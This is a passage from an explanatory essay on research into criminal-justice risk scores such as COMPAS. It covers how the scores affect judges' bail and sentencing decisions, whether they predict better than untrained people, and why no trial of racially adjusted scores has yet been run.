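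Randomized trials are rare, and most recent work studies the effects of policy changes. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers's *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025) compares people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county adopted a risk score. Releases without money bail rose and detention fell, apparently mainly for poor defendants. In Dane County, by contrast, scores had little effect on the judge's decisions.

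### COMPAS in Broward's courts

Few studies have examined how judges use COMPAS scores. Bo Cowgill's *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018) compared Broward defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a boundary between risk bands. People on the two sides should be almost alike apart from the label, but those with the higher label spent longer in jail before trial. This suggests that the label itself affected how long people were held, at least near a boundary. The finding also seems at odds with Judge Hurley's statement to ProPublica that he had stopped relying on the scores.

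For *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues collected more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County adopted COMPAS. They modelled which facts about a case influence whether the sentence includes confinement. People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than similar people had been before, and people rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

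Those results can occur together because the groups have different scores. In ProPublica's figures, 59 per cent of black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Suppose that judges used to confine half of each group, and that with COMPAS they confine 30 per cent of people with low scores and 60 per cent of the rest. Confinement falls to 48 per cent for black defendants and 40 per cent for white defendants. Both groups are confined less often, but a gap of about 7 points has appeared between them, even though judges treat everyone with the same label alike.

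Bahl and colleagues attribute the wider gap to racial bias in the scores, which they trace to past inequality reflected in the data. But any score that tracks rearrest would widen the gap where rearrest rates differ by race, so the gap alone does not show that the scores overstate black defendants' risk. Someone could welcome the change because they want fewer people of every race in prison, or oppose it because they care most about equal treatment between races.

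The comparison with earlier years is the study's main weakness. People sentenced before COMPAS arrived had no scores, so the model has to identify similar people from court records. A change in prosecutors' policy or in the mix of crimes over that period could explain some of the difference. Bahl and colleagues describe their aim as finding potential associations. The study is still closer to the original dispute than the studies of Kentucky, Virginia or Dane County, which involve other tools and, in Virginia's case, a decision other than bail.

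### Can untrained people predict as well as COMPAS?

A score is most useful to a judge if it predicts better than people do unaided. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS does in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the *Science Advances* article that prompted equivant's reply about the number of inputs. They drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's file and wrote a short description of each, giving age, sex, the current charge and previous offences but not race. Online workers each read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. After every answer, they learned whether they were right. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and the table compares their majority vote with COMPAS.

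| | Online workers | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 67% | 65% |
| False positive rate, black / white defendants | 37% / 27% | 40% / 25% |
| False negative rate, black / white defendants | 29% / 40% | 31% / 48% |

Individual workers were right 62 per cent of the time on average, slightly less often than COMPAS. Their error rates differed by the defendant's race even though nobody had told them what it was. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

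Simple Justice's *Who Broke the Sentence-O-Matic 1000* (2018), a post on a legal blog, concluded from the experiment that the effort put into such algorithms had been pointless. Equivant, by contrast, said the results confirmed the tool's accuracy, since its AUC was again about 0.70, and also corrected the number of inputs. Both points are fair, but neither explains what COMPAS adds if two facts from a court file predict equally well.

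ProPublica's cut-off error also affects the accuracy figures. In the corrected file, someone who predicted no new arrest for everybody would be right 64 per cent of the time, so the accuracy of both the workers and COMPAS looks unimpressive by comparison.

Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result. Algorithms beat people on the three other datasets, and the difference was largest when people were not told after each answer whether they had been right. In some tests the algorithm was correct almost 90 per cent of the time and people about 60 per cent. Algorithms also did better than people when both were given a longer list of risk factors.

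Feedback probably helped partly by teaching people the base rate. If only a tenth of defendants have the outcome, a person who keeps predicting it will soon learn that it is rare and start predicting that it won't happen. That would make their predictions much more accurate without making them any better at telling which defendants will have it. Judges get little such feedback. They may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and they never learn what a detained defendant would have done.

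Lin and colleagues' conditions are therefore closer to a judge's work, and their results give a better reason to expect a score to help. But their participants were online workers reading a few lines of text, while a judge can question the lawyers and may know things that no dataset contains. The experiments also compare people against a tool, whereas a court needs to know whether a judge does better with the tool than without it. The Dane County trial made that comparison directly for one judge and one tool, and the judge did no better with the tool.

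### No trial of a debiased score

Hundreds of papers have adjusted risk scores to narrow a racial gap, but no study appears to have given judges such adjusted scores and followed what happened to defendants. Any claim that these methods make court decisions fairer is therefore still a prediction.

The Kentucky estimates suggest that the effect could be small. Suppose an adjusted score gave the lenient recommendation to ten more of every hundred black defendants. If the recommendation raised their chance of lenient bail by 9.4 percentage points, as Albright found for black defendants generally, only about one of the ten would get lenient bail because of it. The effect could be larger or smaller for people near the cut-off. It could also change over time, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia used the scores less after the first few years.

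Judges might also reject the adjustment itself. Some would object if they learned that the threshold depended on race, and others might trust the score less and fall back on their own judgement. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* shows how a technical addition can fail in use. In its small experiment, eight state judges received PSA scores for imaginary defendants, along with explanations of how each score would change if certain facts were different. At first the judges mistook these alternative facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

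A useful trial would randomly give judges either the ordinary score or the adjusted one, and record detention, missed court dates and new arrests for each racial group. It would need many more judges than Dane County's first analysis covered, because the Kentucky results suggest that differences between judges could outweigh the difference between the scores. The rules would also have to stay the same throughout the trial. Kentucky changed its scoring in March 2011, introduced recommendations three months later and replaced the whole tool in 2013. The 2011 law that introduced the recommendations also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so Albright had to leave those cases out to keep the defendants comparable.
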